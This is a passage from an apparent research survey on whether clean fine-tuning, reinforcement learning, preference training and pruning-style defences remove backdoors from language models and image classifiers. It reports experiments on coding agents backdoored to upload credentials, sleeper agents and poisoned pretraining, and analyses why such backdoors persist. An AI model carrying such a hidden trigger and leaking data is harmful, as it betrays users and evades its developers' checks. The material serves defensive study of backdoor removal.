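The RL push also depends on the reward gap Δ, which may be close to zero for many backdoors. An outcome reward depends only on whether the agent finished its task, so an agent that uploads a credentials file on its third turn and fixes the bug on its tenth can still receive full reward. SFT has no equivalent of Δ, because it treats every token other than the target as wrong.

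Boisvert and colleagues tested this kind of reward on their customer-service agent. They ran GRPO on 200 trigger-free retail tasks, starting from a model trained on data with 5% poisoned examples, and based the reward only on whether the agent completed the task. Task success rose from 35.4% to 44.6% after one pass through the tasks, while the backdoor worked as reliably as before. They conclude that an outcome-only reward does not penalize the backdoor when the agent can misbehave and still complete the task.

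That explanation is right about the reward, but the backdoor may have survived this experiment for a different reason. The tasks contained no trigger, so the agent probably made few or no malicious calls, and even a reward that penalized those calls would rarely, if ever, have applied. Testing the explanation would require tasks that contain the trigger, or a backdoor that sometimes activates without it.

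Reinforcement learning corrects a leaking backdoor only if the reward penalises the bad output. With the toy model's gate at 0.3, the bad output has a probability of 0.12 on clean inputs, so the model would sample it often. A reward that penalised it by a full point would correct it nearly as fast as SFT, but an outcome reward that scored it the same as the good output would leave it unchanged.

Some bad actions do interfere with the task. In a variant of their web experiment, Boisvert and colleagues planted a backdoor that, instead of leaking data, sent the agent to an attacker's website. The redirection worked 69% of the time, and the agent completed only 5% of its tasks. They attribute the low completion rate to the redirection taking the agent away from its task. An outcome reward would penalize such an action wherever the model sampled it. By contrast, a quiet data leak takes up at most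 one of the coding agent's 15 turns.

A reward for the whole attempt can even reinforce a bad action by chance, because the advantage multiplies the gradient of every token in the attempt. If the agent uploads the file in one of four attempts and that attempt happens to be the only one that resolves the issue, the upload command gets an advantage of 1.73 along with the useful edits. If uploading has no effect on success, these accidents cancel out on average. With only a few uploads in a run, though, training could still reinforce or discourage uploading overall.

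### The KL penalty

RL on language models often includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it was when RL began. The penalty is the KL divergence between the current model and the reference, multiplied by a weight β. Without it, models in RL often end up writing nonsense that scores well, according to Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Chaudhari and colleagues give the policy that training would reach if it ran to the end:

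```
π_final(o|c) ∝ π_ref(o|c) · exp( r(o) / β )
```

The final model is the reference model with its probabilities reweighted by reward. If two answers earn the same reward, the ratio between their probabilities stays the same. An output with zero probability under the reference model also has zero probability under the final model, whatever its reward.

On clean inputs, the KL penalty hardly affects a rare bad output in either direction. In the toy model, reducing the output's probability from 0.00034 to 0 changes the KL divergence by only 0.00034. Zhan and colleagues also set β to 0.001, which makes the penalty very weak. With that value, the formula allows a reward gap of 1 to change the difference between two scores by up to 1,000, although 150 steps at a small learning rate produce a far smaller change. The penalty is therefore unlikely to explain why their RL stage left the backdoor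 mostly intact.

A stronger penalty could protect a backdoor on tasks that contain the trigger. Casper and colleagues point out that the reference acts as a prior, so its biases can persist through training. When a developer adapts a compromised model, the reference contains the backdoor. In the toy model, the bad output leads by about 12 on triggered inputs. With β at 0.1 and a reward gap of 1, the formula reduces this lead by 10, to about 2, and the final model still gives the bad output 88% of the time. On trigger-free tasks, the penalty never applies directly to the triggered branch, because training computes it only on the inputs it uses.

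### Human feedback, task outcomes and stored pairs

The reward gap depends on where the reward comes from. In RL from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of the model's answers, and developers train a separate reward model to predict their choices. The usual formula makes the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B depend on the difference between the two rewards:

```
P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp( −(R(A) − R(B)) ))
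```

A difference of 2 means people prefer A about 88% of the time. A reward model of this kind can penalise an insult or a leaked password even if the rest of the answer is useful, so the reward gap for a bad output is usually larger than with a task-outcome reward. But the reward model can only score a bad output that the language model produces, and the average push still contains the factor p(1 − p). Casper and colleagues warn that reward models tend to be inaccurate on answers unlike those that people compared. If nobody saw anything like the backdoor's output while giving feedback, the reward model could give it almost any score.

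Direct preference optimisation (DPO) often appears in the same discussions, but it trains on stored pairs of answers, a preferred one and a rejected one, without sampling from the model. Chaudhari and colleagues describe it as replacing RL with a reformulated objective. The objective follows from the two formulas above. Solving the KL formula for the reward gives β·log(π/π_ref) plus a constant that is the same for both answers. Substituting this into the preference formula removes the need for a reward model:

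```
m        = log[ π(preferred) / π_ref(preferred) ] − log[ π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected) ]
DPO loss = log( 1 + exp(−β·m) )
```

At the start of training the model equals the reference, so m is 0. If a pair has the toy model's good output as the preferred answer and the bad output as the rejected one, the initial push on the bad output's score is β/2, whatever its probability. With β at 0.1 that is 0.05, about 150 times the push from SFT on a clean input. Because this push does not depend on the output's probability, DPO, unlike RL, can act on an output that the model would never sample.

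DPO has this advantage only if the stored pairs contain the bad output, and a developer who doesn't know about the backdoor has no reason to include it. Ordinary pairs contain two ordinary answers, whose tokens can come from another model or an earlier version of the same one. DPO, like SFT, can therefore train on text that the current model would rarely write, and so change shared parameters. Where the two answers begin with the same words, the gradients from those words cancel.

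DPO is also subject to the gate, so a developer who rejected the bad output in thousands of trigger-free pairs would mostly lower the baseline b.

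## Does supervised fine-tuning remove more than reinforcement learning?

The coding agents lost most of their attack success during clean SFT and almost none during the RL that followed. This is some evidence that SFT removes more of a backdoor than RL does, but the two stages differed in much more than their method, and studies of other backdoors have had mixed results.

### The coding agents after RL

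Zhan and colleagues measured attack success on 100 triggered transcripts after the SFT stage and again after 150 steps of GRPO. The table includes their results from the earlier data split.

| Agent | Random place, before RL | Random place, after RL | Earliest place, before RL | Earliest place, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 8% | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| 7B | 20% | 20% | 2% | 2% |
| 30B | 7% | 8% | 6% | 12% |
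| 3B, earlier division | 49% | 55% | not reported | not reported |
| 7B, earlier division | 40% | 44% | 51% | 70% |

An agent that responds to only 7% or 8% of triggers leaves RL little to remove, so it helps that the team also tested versions with more durable backdoors. After SFT, these still responded to 21% (3B), 74% (7B) and 37% (30B) of triggers at a random place. After RL, they responded to 22%, 76% and 36%. With the trigger at the earliest place, the response rate after RL rose from 34% to 42% for the 7B version, fell from 34% to 33% for the 30B version, and stayed at 1% for the 3B version.

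### RL worked only on what SFT had left

RL started with agents that had already been through 3,000 clean updates, so whatever clean training removes easily was already gone. A fairer comparison would continue from that point with each method. For the 7B agent, another 3,100 SFT updates on the same transcripts reduced attack success from 20% to 17%, while RL left it at 20%. That difference is too small to detect with 100 test cases, so SFT on familiar data did no measurably better than RL.

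SFT on new transcripts did much better, cutting attack success from 17% to 2%. The RL tasks were probably new to the agent too, since they came from a different collection than the SFT transcripts, but in RL the agent wrote all the attempts itself. SFT may have done better because outside text disturbs old behaviour more than the model's own text does, but it could equally be because the new transcripts recorded failed attempts or because the SFT run could move the weights much farther.

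Zhan and colleagues report no run in which RL directly followed the planting stage, so we don't know whether RL would have left attack success near 100% or reduced it as SFT did.

### How far each stage could move the weights

With an optimiser like AdamW, the learning rate times the number of updates roughly limits how far any one weight can move.

The number of updates in an RL step depends on how the training software counts its minibatches, the portions into which it splits each step's attempts. For the 7B and 30B agents, a step had 128 attempts at 32 tasks, and the minibatch setting was 32. If the setting counts attempts, each step contained four updates. If it counts tasks, each step contained one. (The 3B agent's settings were in the same proportion.)

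```
SFT:                        3,000 updates × 5 × 10⁻⁵ = 0.15
RL, four updates per step:    600 updates × 5 × 10⁻⁷ = 0.0003      (500 times smaller)
RL, one update per step:      150 updates × 5 × 10⁻⁷ = 0.000075    (2,000 times smaller)
```

The RL learning rate also decayed to a tenth of its peak over the run, which nearly doubles both ratios. The whole RL stage could therefore move a weight at most about as far as six SFT updates could, and perhaps only as far as one or two. Six SFT updates would be very unlikely to remove a backdoor that had survived 3,000.

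An SFT run with a similar limit on weight changes had much the same result as the RL stage. Boisvert and colleagues fine-tuned their customer-service agent on clean examples, with each weight again able to move by at most about 0.0003, and attack success stayed above 90%. The agent and the backdoor were different from those in the coding study, so this is only a rough control, but it suggests that update size explains a good part of the gap between that study's two stages.

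RL hardly changed the coding agents' ordinary abilities either. The 7B agent went from resolving 20 of 300 issues to resolving 27, a difference of about one standard error. The 3B agent stayed at 20, and the 30B agent went from 16 to 14. If 150 steps of RL had so little effect on the behaviour that the reward measured, the lack of change in the triggered behaviour is weak evidence about RL in general.

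These products are only upper limits, and behaviour doesn't change in proportion to distance. In the sleeper-agent experiments with Llama models, cutting the SFT learning rate to a third made removal more than ten times slower, so a rate a hundred times lower might have even less effect than the ratios suggest.

A developer who plans to use settings like these can still conclude that the RL stage did not clean up what SFT had left. Comparing the methods themselves would require starting both from the same backdoored model and training until each had changed the model's behaviour on clean inputs by the same amount. KL divergence would be a reasonable measure of this change, since it was the best predictor of forgetting in the experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues. The comparison should also track the backdoor loss, which would show the backdoor weakening long before attack success fell. None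 of the studies discussed here includes such a test.

### What 100 test cases can establish

With 100 test cases, an attack success rate of 20% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 13% to 29%. The interval is about 3% to 14% for a rate of 7%, and about 4% to 15% for 8%. Changes of a point or two between stages are therefore too small to be meaningful. The uncertainty comes from the choice of 100 transcripts and from having a single RL run for each agent. Repeating the same test would give the same result, because the agents always wrote their most probable next token.

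The rise from 6% to 12% in the 30B agent is also weak evidence. The team used the same transcripts before and after, so the strength of the evidence depends on how many changed in each direction. The evidence is strongest if the agent kept its six uploads and added six new ones. If a change in either direction were equally likely, six changes would all go the same way about 3% of the time. If the agent instead lost two uploads and gained eight, a split at least that uneven would happen about 11% of the time.

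One result at the 3% level is also unremarkable when there are many to choose from. Zhan and colleagues give 17 before-and-after pairs for RL, counting both divisions of the data, both trigger positions and the agents with more durable backdoors. Attack success rose in nine pairs, fell in three and did not change in five. If rises and falls were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as nine to three would occur about 15% of the time. The sizes of the changes are more uneven than the counts, because each fall was a single point and the rises were as large as 19. The pairs are not independent, though, because two often come from the same RL run.

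The rise from 51% to 70% in the 7B agent is harder to dismiss, because the choice of test transcripts probably doesn't explain it. Even if the two sets of successful transcripts overlapped as little as possible, so that the agent lost 30 uploads and gained 49, the net gain of 19 would be about twice its standard error. Any greater overlap would make the result stronger. But a second RL run might have ended at a different rate, and attack success had already risen and fallen during SFT. In the main division of the data, the rate on the same test was 2% both before and after.

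### Why attack success might rise

RL on clean tasks gives the agent no reason to upload credentials more often, so any real rise needs another explanation. Part of it may be that attack success is a coarse measure. If clean SFT has left the upload command only slightly more or less likely than the alternative on many transcripts, a small shift in shared parameters can change the outcome on many of them at once. Consistent with this, attack success rose by an average of 5.8 points in the six pairs that started between 34% and 51%, compared with 0.9 points in the other eleven. This would explain why some changes were large, but not why all the large ones were rises.

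Attack success could also rise because the agent becomes more capable. Only working tool calls count as uploads, so an agent that gets better at writing them could succeed where it had narrowly failed before. The resolved issues don't support this explanation. The 30B agent's attack success at the earliest place doubled while it resolved slightly fewer issues, and the 7B agent resolved more issues in the main division while its attack success stayed at 2%.

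The trigger's position may also matter. The three largest rises, of 6, 8 and 19 points, occurred with the trigger at the earliest place, though a 6-point rise also occurred at a random place, in the 3B agent. Every RL attempt begins at the start of a task, so RL trains the agent's opening moves in every attempt but its later moves only in attempts that last long enough. Updates that make the agent more likely to run shell commands early on might also make the upload command more likely there. Nobody has tested this, and four of the seven pairs at the earliest place showed no rise.

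Zhan and colleagues say it remains unresolved what causes the increases and whether they can be reproduced. The obvious next step would be to repeat the RL stage with several random seeds, which would show whether the increases are more than random variation.

### The customer-service agent

Boisvert and colleagues started RL directly from a backdoored model, without clean SFT first. They continued their GRPO run for two more passes after the first, and tested the agent three times on each of 115 other tasks.

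| Training | Tasks completed | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 35.4% | 99.7% |
| One pass | 44.6% | 99.7% |
| Two passes | 45.6% | 99.7% |
| Three passes | 45.3% | 99.6% |

This is better evidence than the coding study in one respect, because RL clearly changed the agent's ordinary behaviour while the triggered behaviour stayed the same.

But attack success was at its ceiling, so RL might have halved the malicious call's lead in score without changing the results in the table. The team didn't report the backdoor loss, so we can't rule this out.

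The study's backdoor also survived clean SFT in the same customer-service setting. The SFT run started from a model with ten times the share of poisoned training data, so the two experiments don't show which method removes more.

Boisvert and colleagues suggest process supervision, in which a reward model scores each step rather than the final outcome, as a possible remedy. However, trigger-free tasks would still produce almost no leaks to penalise.

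### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Both studies used rewards for completing tasks. There is much less evidence about RL from human feedback, and it comes mainly from two studies that reached opposite results.

The older one is the 2024 Sleeper Agents study. According to Zhan and colleagues, it used PPO with a preference model that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers. Backdoors that made the models insert security holes into code remained active. In one configuration, the models inserted holes slightly more often after RL, and the researchers considered noise and improved ability as explanations. Improved ability is a more plausible explanation here than for the coding agents, since writing code with a working vulnerability takes programming skill.

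The same study also comes closest to directly comparing SFT and RL. According to Souly and colleagues, it found that SFT was more effective, especially on smaller models. But the team that rebuilt the experiment with Llama models reports that the original study compared model sizes only for RL. If so, the finding about smaller models is not about SFT. The rebuilt experiment did not include RL, so it did not test either result.

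Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, found that clean PPO nearly eliminated a backdoor. They used Llama-3 8B and Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. During SFT, the models learned to refuse harmful requests unless a short English sentence asking for an honest answer followed. Before the preference stage, the models complied with more than 90% of harmful requests with this trigger and almost none without it.

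The team then trained a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers, taken from a public Anthropic harmlessness dataset, and ran PPO against it. None of this data contained the trigger. Attack success fell to near zero in all four models. A separate reward model also scored triggered and untriggered answers in much the same range, so the triggered answers were no longer noticeably more harmful in their details either.

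Several differences could explain the conflict with the Sleeper Agents result. The clean data closely resembled the triggered inputs, since both consisted largely of harmful or sensitive requests and differed mainly by one sentence. PPO could therefore strengthen refusal in almost the same context in which the trigger appeared. The models may also have complied with some of the clean requests, which came from a different collection than the test requests. The reward model would then have had bad answers to penalise, so the usual argument about outputs that a model never samples would not apply. Counting such answers among the PPO samples would show whether this happened.

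The strength of the backdoors may also matter. Sanderson and colleagues planted theirs with about 90 poisoned examples among 24,500, while the coding agents learned theirs from 2,345 pairs. A backdoor can succeed more than 90% of the time even if the model scores the backdoored response only slightly above the alternatives, and clean training could quickly erase a lead that small.

The training was also far more intensive than in the coding study. The team ran PPO at a learning rate of 8 × 10⁻⁵ on a LoRA adapter and, in their longest pipeline, tested checkpoints after as many as 7,500 steps. A LoRA rate isn't directly comparable to a rate for full weights, but they chose it to match the performance of full fine-tuning. The KL penalty was 300 times stronger than in the coding study but still did not preserve the backdoor.

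Sanderson and colleagues' result shows that RL with human feedback can remove a backdoor even when its training data don't contain the trigger, at least when the clean data are this close to the triggered inputs. It doesn't show that RL removes more than SFT, because they did not compare PPO with another stage of clean SFT.

### Removed or only deactivated?

Sanderson and colleagues say that clean preference training deactivates the backdoor without eliminating it. They base this on runs in which an attacker also poisoned the preference data. Poisoning only the preference data had almost no effect through PPO, and a backdoor planted only during SFT did not survive clean PPO, but poisoning both stages worked in the larger models.

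This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the combined runs started from the backdoored SFT model, not from a model already trained with clean PPO. The starting model still complied with triggered requests, so the poisoned reward model could reinforce that behaviour and keep it from eroding, without having to restore it.

Another of their experiments, which is closer to a real test, put a clean DPO stage between the backdoored SFT and the poisoned PPO. The poisoned PPO could then no longer restore the backdoor. This suggests that the DPO stage removed the backdoor more thoroughly than "deactivated" implies. It also fits the sampling argument, because PPO can only reinforce triggered compliance if the model still produces some. A stricter test would be an SFT stage on a few triggered examples, since it could show how much faster the treated model relearns the behaviour than a model that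 never had it.

### Adding DPO after SFT

DPO learns from stored pairs of answers, so results with DPO don't test the sampling argument, but they do help show whether a preference stage removes a backdoor that SFT has left in place. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) trained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then applied SFT and DPO in sequence. The backdoors were introduced during pretraining, so the later stages more closely match what a developer would do with a compromised base model.

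One backdoor made the models answer with random characters. After SFT and then DPO, the models still produced gibberish on up to 100% of triggered prompts. Without the trigger, their answers were no more likely to be gibberish than those of clean models. DPO used the same two datasets as SFT, so the models had already learned the preferred answers when DPO began. By the residual argument, that would have made the backdoor harder for DPO to remove, though DPO also trains the models on the rejected answers, which were new.

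Another backdoor, meant to make the models comply with harmful requests, did not measurably persist. A safety classifier found no consistent difference between poisoned and clean models after both stages. Yet Zhang and colleagues found that the trigger still changed the models' behaviour drastically, often making their answers incoherent, so an attack success rate of zero did not mean that the trigger had stopped working. They suggest that the models may not have been capable enough to learn the intended behaviour. If so, clean training had less to remove than the attack's low success rate implies.

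Clean DPO also brought attack success to near zero in the experiments by Sanderson and colleagues, at a tenth of their SFT learning rate. But a trace remained on a finer measure, the average reward score. In a Llama model whose DPO data contained a different trigger but not the original one, the score was 1.14 for answers without a trigger and 0.44 for answers with the original trigger. After the corresponding PPO run, the original trigger made no measurable difference. The poisoned pairs for the other trigger may have affected the DPO result, so this is at most a hint that PPO removed more than DPO.

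Across these studies, the type of behaviour predicts whether a backdoor survives about as well as the training method does. Harmful compliance did not survive SFT on harmless instructions in the experiments by Souly and colleagues, or either PPO or DPO in those by Sanderson and colleagues. Gibberish, insecure code and data leaks survived at least one preference or RL stage. A likely reason is that safety data contain many requests like the ones that accompanied the trigger, with refusals as the preferred answers, whereas ordinary training data seldom contain anything so similar to a triggered upload of credentials. The comparison is confounded because the backdoors also differed in strength, which only the coding-agent study measured.

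## Experiments that force clean data to reach the triggered pathway

If backdoors survive clean fine-tuning because their gates are closed and the residuals are small, then opening the gates, enlarging the residuals or moving the weights some other way should remove them. Between 2018 and 2024, researchers tried all of these on image classifiers. Those networks are small and old by current standards, and only a few of the ideas have been tested comparably on language models.

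### Pruning the units that clean data leave idle

Liu and colleagues proposed a remedy called fine-pruning alongside their near-zero-gradient explanation. They ran clean inputs through a backdoored network, recorded the average activity of each unit in the last convolutional layer, and deleted units, least active first, until accuracy on clean inputs had dropped by more than 4%. They then fine-tuned the rest of the network on clean data. They tried this on networks that recognised faces (triggered by a pair of sunglasses), spoken digits (a noise pattern) and traffic signs (a sticky note).

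| Network | No treatment | Pruning only | Fine-tuning only | Pruning, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Spoken digits | 77% | 13% | 44% | 2% |
| Traffic signs | 99% | 35% | 92% | 29% |

The speech and traffic results fit the explanation, since these backdoors largely depended on units that clean data didn't activate. But most of the effect came from pruning, which deleted the pathway, so the results provide little evidence about gradients. The traffic figures are also hard to interpret because any wrong answer counts as a successful attack, including ordinary mistakes on a sign with a note stuck to it.

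The face result doesn't fit, because fine-tuning alone removed the backdoor even though the backdoor units in that network were clearly idle on clean inputs. The fine-tuning presumably changed something else that the backdoor needed, such as weights in other layers that the network also uses for ordinary faces.

Liu and colleagues also tested networks whose backdoors ran through the same units as ordinary inputs. Clean fine-tuning should work better on these networks, because clean data activates those units and so gives them a gradient. It did for traffic signs, where it left 42% attack success, compared with 92% on the other backdoored networks. For spoken digits it worked slightly worse, leaving 52% compared with 44%, and for faces it left 0% on both.

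Zhu and colleagues later measured the effect of pruning alone on CIFAR-10 classifiers. Pruning lowered clean accuracy by 9 to 12 points, but attack success stayed above 97% for seven of eight backdoors, so these backdoors did not depend on the deleted units. Fine-tuning still removed backdoors far better from the pruned networks than from the intact ones. For the backdoor triggered by a blended image, attack success was 8% after fine-tuning the pruned network and 82% after fine-tuning the intact one. Fine-tuning likely works better after pruning because a pruned classifier makes many mistakes on clean images, and correcting them changes weights that the backdoor also uses.

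The benefit is not reliable, however. In the same experiments, pruning before fine-tuning left one backdoor with 79% attack success, compared with 11% for fine-tuning alone. *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (Wei, Liu and Zha, 2024) used the same kind of network and dataset and found that the blended-image backdoor still had 99% attack success after fine-pruning. Averaged over seven backdoors, attack success was 52% after fine-pruning and 39% after plain fine-tuning.

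*ToxScreen* (2026) reports that pruning half of the attention heads in language models cut the success rate of a refusal-suppressing backdoor from about 21% to about 10%. Pruning half of the MLP layers, the blocks between the attention layers, cut it to about 7%. The pruned models kept about 75% of their score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, but guessing alone earns 25%, so they lost nearly half of what they had scored above chance. The pruning therefore damaged the backdoor only somewhat more than it damaged the models' general performance.

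Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2025), in *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs*, compared six ways to choose which attention heads to remove when the trigger is unknown. Choosing heads by their gradients worked best when the trigger was a sentence structure, but two other methods held up better when it was a writing style, so a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't tell which method to use.

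### Noise that raises the clean loss

Liu and colleagues suggested adding noise to a network's parameters before fine-tuning, since enough noise would make any network forget its backdoor. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *BAN*, use a more targeted version. They multiply each neuron's weights by a factor close to 1, and choose the factors to raise the loss on clean images as much as possible within a fixed limit. They then fine-tune on both versions of the network:

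```
total loss = clean loss of the network
           + 0.5 · clean loss of the network with noise added
```

Both terms use clean images with their correct labels. The idea is that switching on a classifier's backdoor is the quickest way to make it fail on clean images. Suppose the noise raises the gate on a clean input from 0.001 to 0.5 in the gated toy model. The bad output's probability rises from 0.00034 to 0.88, and the gradient on the backdoor's strength v rises from 3.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 0.44, about 1.3 million times larger. The correct label then acts on the backdoor almost as it would on a triggered input.

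The noise appears to activate the triggered pathway. As Xu and colleagues increased it, backdoored classifiers assigned more images from every class to the attacker's class. A clean classifier made fewer mistakes under the same noise, and its mistakes were not concentrated in that class.

The team used 5% of the CIFAR-10 training set and 25 passes through it, and compared fine-tuning with and without the noise term.

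| Backdoor trigger | No treatment | Plain fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch (BadNets) | 99.4% | 87.8% | 2.0% |
| Blended image | 100% | 100% | 4.1% |
| Slight warping | 99.4% | 1.1% | 0.9% |
| Pattern that varies by image | 97.9% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Reduced colour depth | 99.9% | 4.5% | 2.6% |

Adding noise lowered average clean accuracy from 93.8% to 92.4%. The gate explanation predicts the large gains on the patch and the blended image. For the other three triggers, plain fine-tuning had already removed the backdoor. Xu and colleagues give the usual explanation that plain fine-tuning fails because clean data don't activate the backdoor, but that should apply to all five triggers. On two harder image sets, they tested only the three backdoors that plain fine-tuning removes, so those results don't show whether noise helps.

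The patch result also depends on the amount of plain fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues used the same share of clean data with twice the learning rate and four times as many passes, and plain fine-tuning left a similar patch backdoor at 1.7%. So noise may have sped up a removal that longer fine-tuning would also have achieved. The blended-image backdoor is the better test, because the longer fine-tuning barely weakened it.

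The noise may also work for reasons unrelated to the backdoor. It raises the clean loss, so the gradients on all weights grow and training disturbs the whole network more. Comparing it with random noise that raises the clean loss by the same amount would help separate the two effects.

### Sharpness-aware fine-tuning

Zhu and colleagues started from the other half of the explanation, the small residual of a classifier that already fits its clean images. They replaced ordinary gradient steps with sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights whose neighbours also have a low loss:

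```
1. compute the clean gradient at the current weights w
2. move uphill along it to a nearby point w + e, where the clean loss is higher
3. compute the clean gradient at w + e
4. apply that gradient to the original weights w
```

The length of the uphill move does not depend on the size of the gradient, so the move increases the errors of even a classifier that fits its data almost perfectly. In the toy model, raising the baseline b until the two outputs were equally likely on a clean input would raise the residual from 0.00034 to 0.5. The gradient on v would grow about 1,500 times, to 5 × 10⁻⁴, with the gate still closed. Opening the gate produces a far larger gradient, but this one is large enough to matter over a long run.

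Across ten CIFAR-10 backdoors, attack success averaged 95.7% before treatment, 38.8% after plain fine-tuning and 2.5% after sharpness-aware fine-tuning. Clean accuracy didn't suffer. Plain fine-tuning brought five of the ten below 11% but left four above 65%, so its average isn't typical of the individual backdoors. Sharpness-aware fine-tuning brought those four below 5%.

Plain fine-tuning was also erratic. One backdoor's attack success rate was 99.7% after fine-tuning on 1% of the training images, 35.5% after 5%, and 99.6% after 10%. No account of pressure predicts that a backdoor will survive better with twice as much clean data, so a single run of plain fine-tuning is an unreliable baseline for these comparisons.

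As the explanation predicts, neurons that responded more strongly to the trigger had larger gradients than the rest under the new method, but not under plain fine-tuning. However, the method is designed to move large weights further, and Zhu and colleagues found that backdoor-related neurons tend to have large weights. The method might therefore work mainly by shrinking large weights, which would weaken a backdoor whether or not its gate was closed.

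A result from Wei and colleagues gives some support to the residual account. They tested classifiers whose weights lay in an unusually flat region, where small moves hardly raise the loss. There the uphill step should produce little extra residual, so on this account sharpness-aware fine-tuning should lose its advantage. In the flattest case, sharpness-aware fine-tuning left the patch backdoor at 55% and the blended-image backdoor at 92%, compared with 71% and 82% for plain fine-tuning.

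Comparable tests of noise or sharpness-aware fine-tuning on backdoored language models are hard to find. The closest comparison may be the pirate-speech training of the Llama sleeper agents, which also created large residuals on clean prompts. The backdoor came back once those models learned to speak normally again. The image studies mostly report attack success straight after treatment, which doesn't show whether the backdoor is gone or only suppressed.

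### Moving the weights away from their starting point

Wei and colleagues fine-tuned four backdoored classifiers on all the clean samples they had, then tested weights along the straight line from the starting weights through the fine-tuned weights, out to twice the distance. Between the starting and fine-tuned weights, the clean loss fell steadily, but the backdoor loss stayed low for every attack except the patch. Further along the line, the backdoor loss rose sharply and attack success dropped, with little harm to clean performance. Fine-tuning had therefore moved the weights in a useful direction, but not far enough.

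They explain this with a second-order approximation. If the starting weights are a minimum of the backdoor loss, its gradient there is zero, so the increase in loss is proportional to the square of the distance moved.

The score lead that the coding agents' backdoors had to lose better explains the sharp rise. Suppose a lead of 10.9 falls by 6 on the way to the fine-tuned weights and by 6 again over the same distance beyond them. The backdoor loss is then 0.007 at the fine-tuned weights, where the bad output still has a probability of 99.3%. At twice the distance, the loss is 1.4 and the probability is 25%. The quadratic formula would put the loss there at only 0.03, which would leave the backdoor working.

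The team's method, distance-driven detoxification, pushes selected weights as far as possible from their starting values, with a penalty whenever the clean loss exceeds a set limit. It also constrains the weights' overall size, because scaling them up would increase the distance without changing the predicted class.

Unlike the other methods, this one doesn't need clean data to produce any gradient on the triggered pathway. The distance term pushes on all the selected weights, including those that clean data never use, and the clean loss only limits where they can go. In the toy model, changing v from 20 to −20 shifts the bad output's score on a clean input by just 0.04, so the clean loss would do little to prevent the change. The closed gate protects v from ordinary fine-tuning, but here it lets the distance term change v. The distance term doesn't favour a direction, however, so it could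 just as well move v to 60. This is probably another reason the limit on the weights' size matters, since it stops them from simply growing.

| Backdoor trigger | Plain fine-tuning | Distance-driven |
|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 1.5% | 0.7% |
| Blended image | 96.1% | 0.2% |
| Slight warping | 17.1% | 0.04% |
| Low-frequency pattern | 78.4% | 1.3% |
| Pattern that varies by image | 1.7% | 0.06% |

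The method also worked in the flat regions where sharpness-aware fine-tuning failed, leaving attack success at 2.7% or less. Loosening the limit on the clean loss, which lets the weights move further, slightly reduced both attack success and clean accuracy. These results fit the view that plain fine-tuning fails because it moves the relevant weights too little.

It doesn't show that closed gates are the reason. The team applied the distance term only to the linear layers, which in this network means the final layer that turns features into class scores. Pushing that layer far away while keeping clean accuracy amounts to relearning it from clean data, which would probably remove a backdoor's connection to its class whatever the gradients were. A language model has no small final layer to replace, since its last layer scores tens of thousands of tokens and all of the model's output passes through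 it.

*A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) describes a related method for language models called fine-mixing. The developer mixes the backdoored weights with those of a clean pretrained model, then fine-tunes the mixture on clean data. According to the survey, this is especially effective against backdoors in the word embeddings, the vectors that represent words inside the model, when a separate step also cleans the embeddings. Mixing moves every weight in a direction known to be safe, without needing a gradient. If the clean model in the toy example has the same baseline and no backdoor, a half-and-half mixture cuts v to 10, which leaves the bad output with a probability of 88% on triggered inputs. Keeping only 30% of the backdoored weights cuts v to 6 and the probability to 12%. Real networks don't respond to mixing this simply, and the method needs a clean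 ancestor of the model, which doesn't exist if someone planted the backdoor during pretraining.

### Correct answers to triggered prompts

A developer who knows the trigger doesn't need any of this and can instead train the model on triggered prompts with correct answers. In the toy model, about 13 such updates had the same effect as roughly 35 million clean ones, because the trigger opens the gate.

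*Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) studies backdoor removal, assuming the defender knows the trigger. It counts removal as successful if the model answers a triggered prompt as the backdoored model answered the same prompt without the trigger, and if its answers to ordinary prompts do not change. The developer could therefore collect the model's answers to ordinary prompts and train it to give the same answers when the trigger is present. Nobody would need to write new answers, and the training text would stay close to what the model already writes.

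Souly and colleagues did not test training on triggered prompts with correct answers. Their German questions with English answers come close, but these corrected the bad output without using the trigger. Another of their results offers indirect evidence. When they fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo on a mixture of clean and triggered examples, between 50 and 90 triggered examples were enough to bring the language-switching backdoor above 80% attack success, whether the mixture held 1,000 examples or 100,000, so the extra clean data barely weakened the backdoor. If the model learns as efficiently from correct answers as from bad ones, a similar number of correct answers to triggered prompts might reverse the behaviour, but unlearning a behaviour may not take the same effort as learning it.

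Image classifiers allow a closer test because some defences guess the trigger. Neural Cleanse (2019) searches for a small change to images that makes the classifier choose one particular class, then retrains the classifier to label images with that change correctly. In the comparison by Wei and colleagues, it reduced attack success to 7.5% or less for five of seven backdoors. For the other two, attack success stayed at 98.3% and 99.9%, and clean accuracy was identical to that of the untreated classifier, so the method had evidently changed nothing. Its success depended on finding a usable stand-in for the trigger.

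Even training on the real trigger may not remove the backdoor if other inputs also set it off, as substitute words did in the neuron-pruning study of language models. In the toy model, a correct answer to a triggered prompt puts about 50 times as much gradient on v as on the detector's score. Training would mostly weaken the output that all the variants share, so the variants should stop working too. A real network might instead learn to ignore the exact string and still respond to similar ones, so a developer should also test near-variants that were not in the training data.
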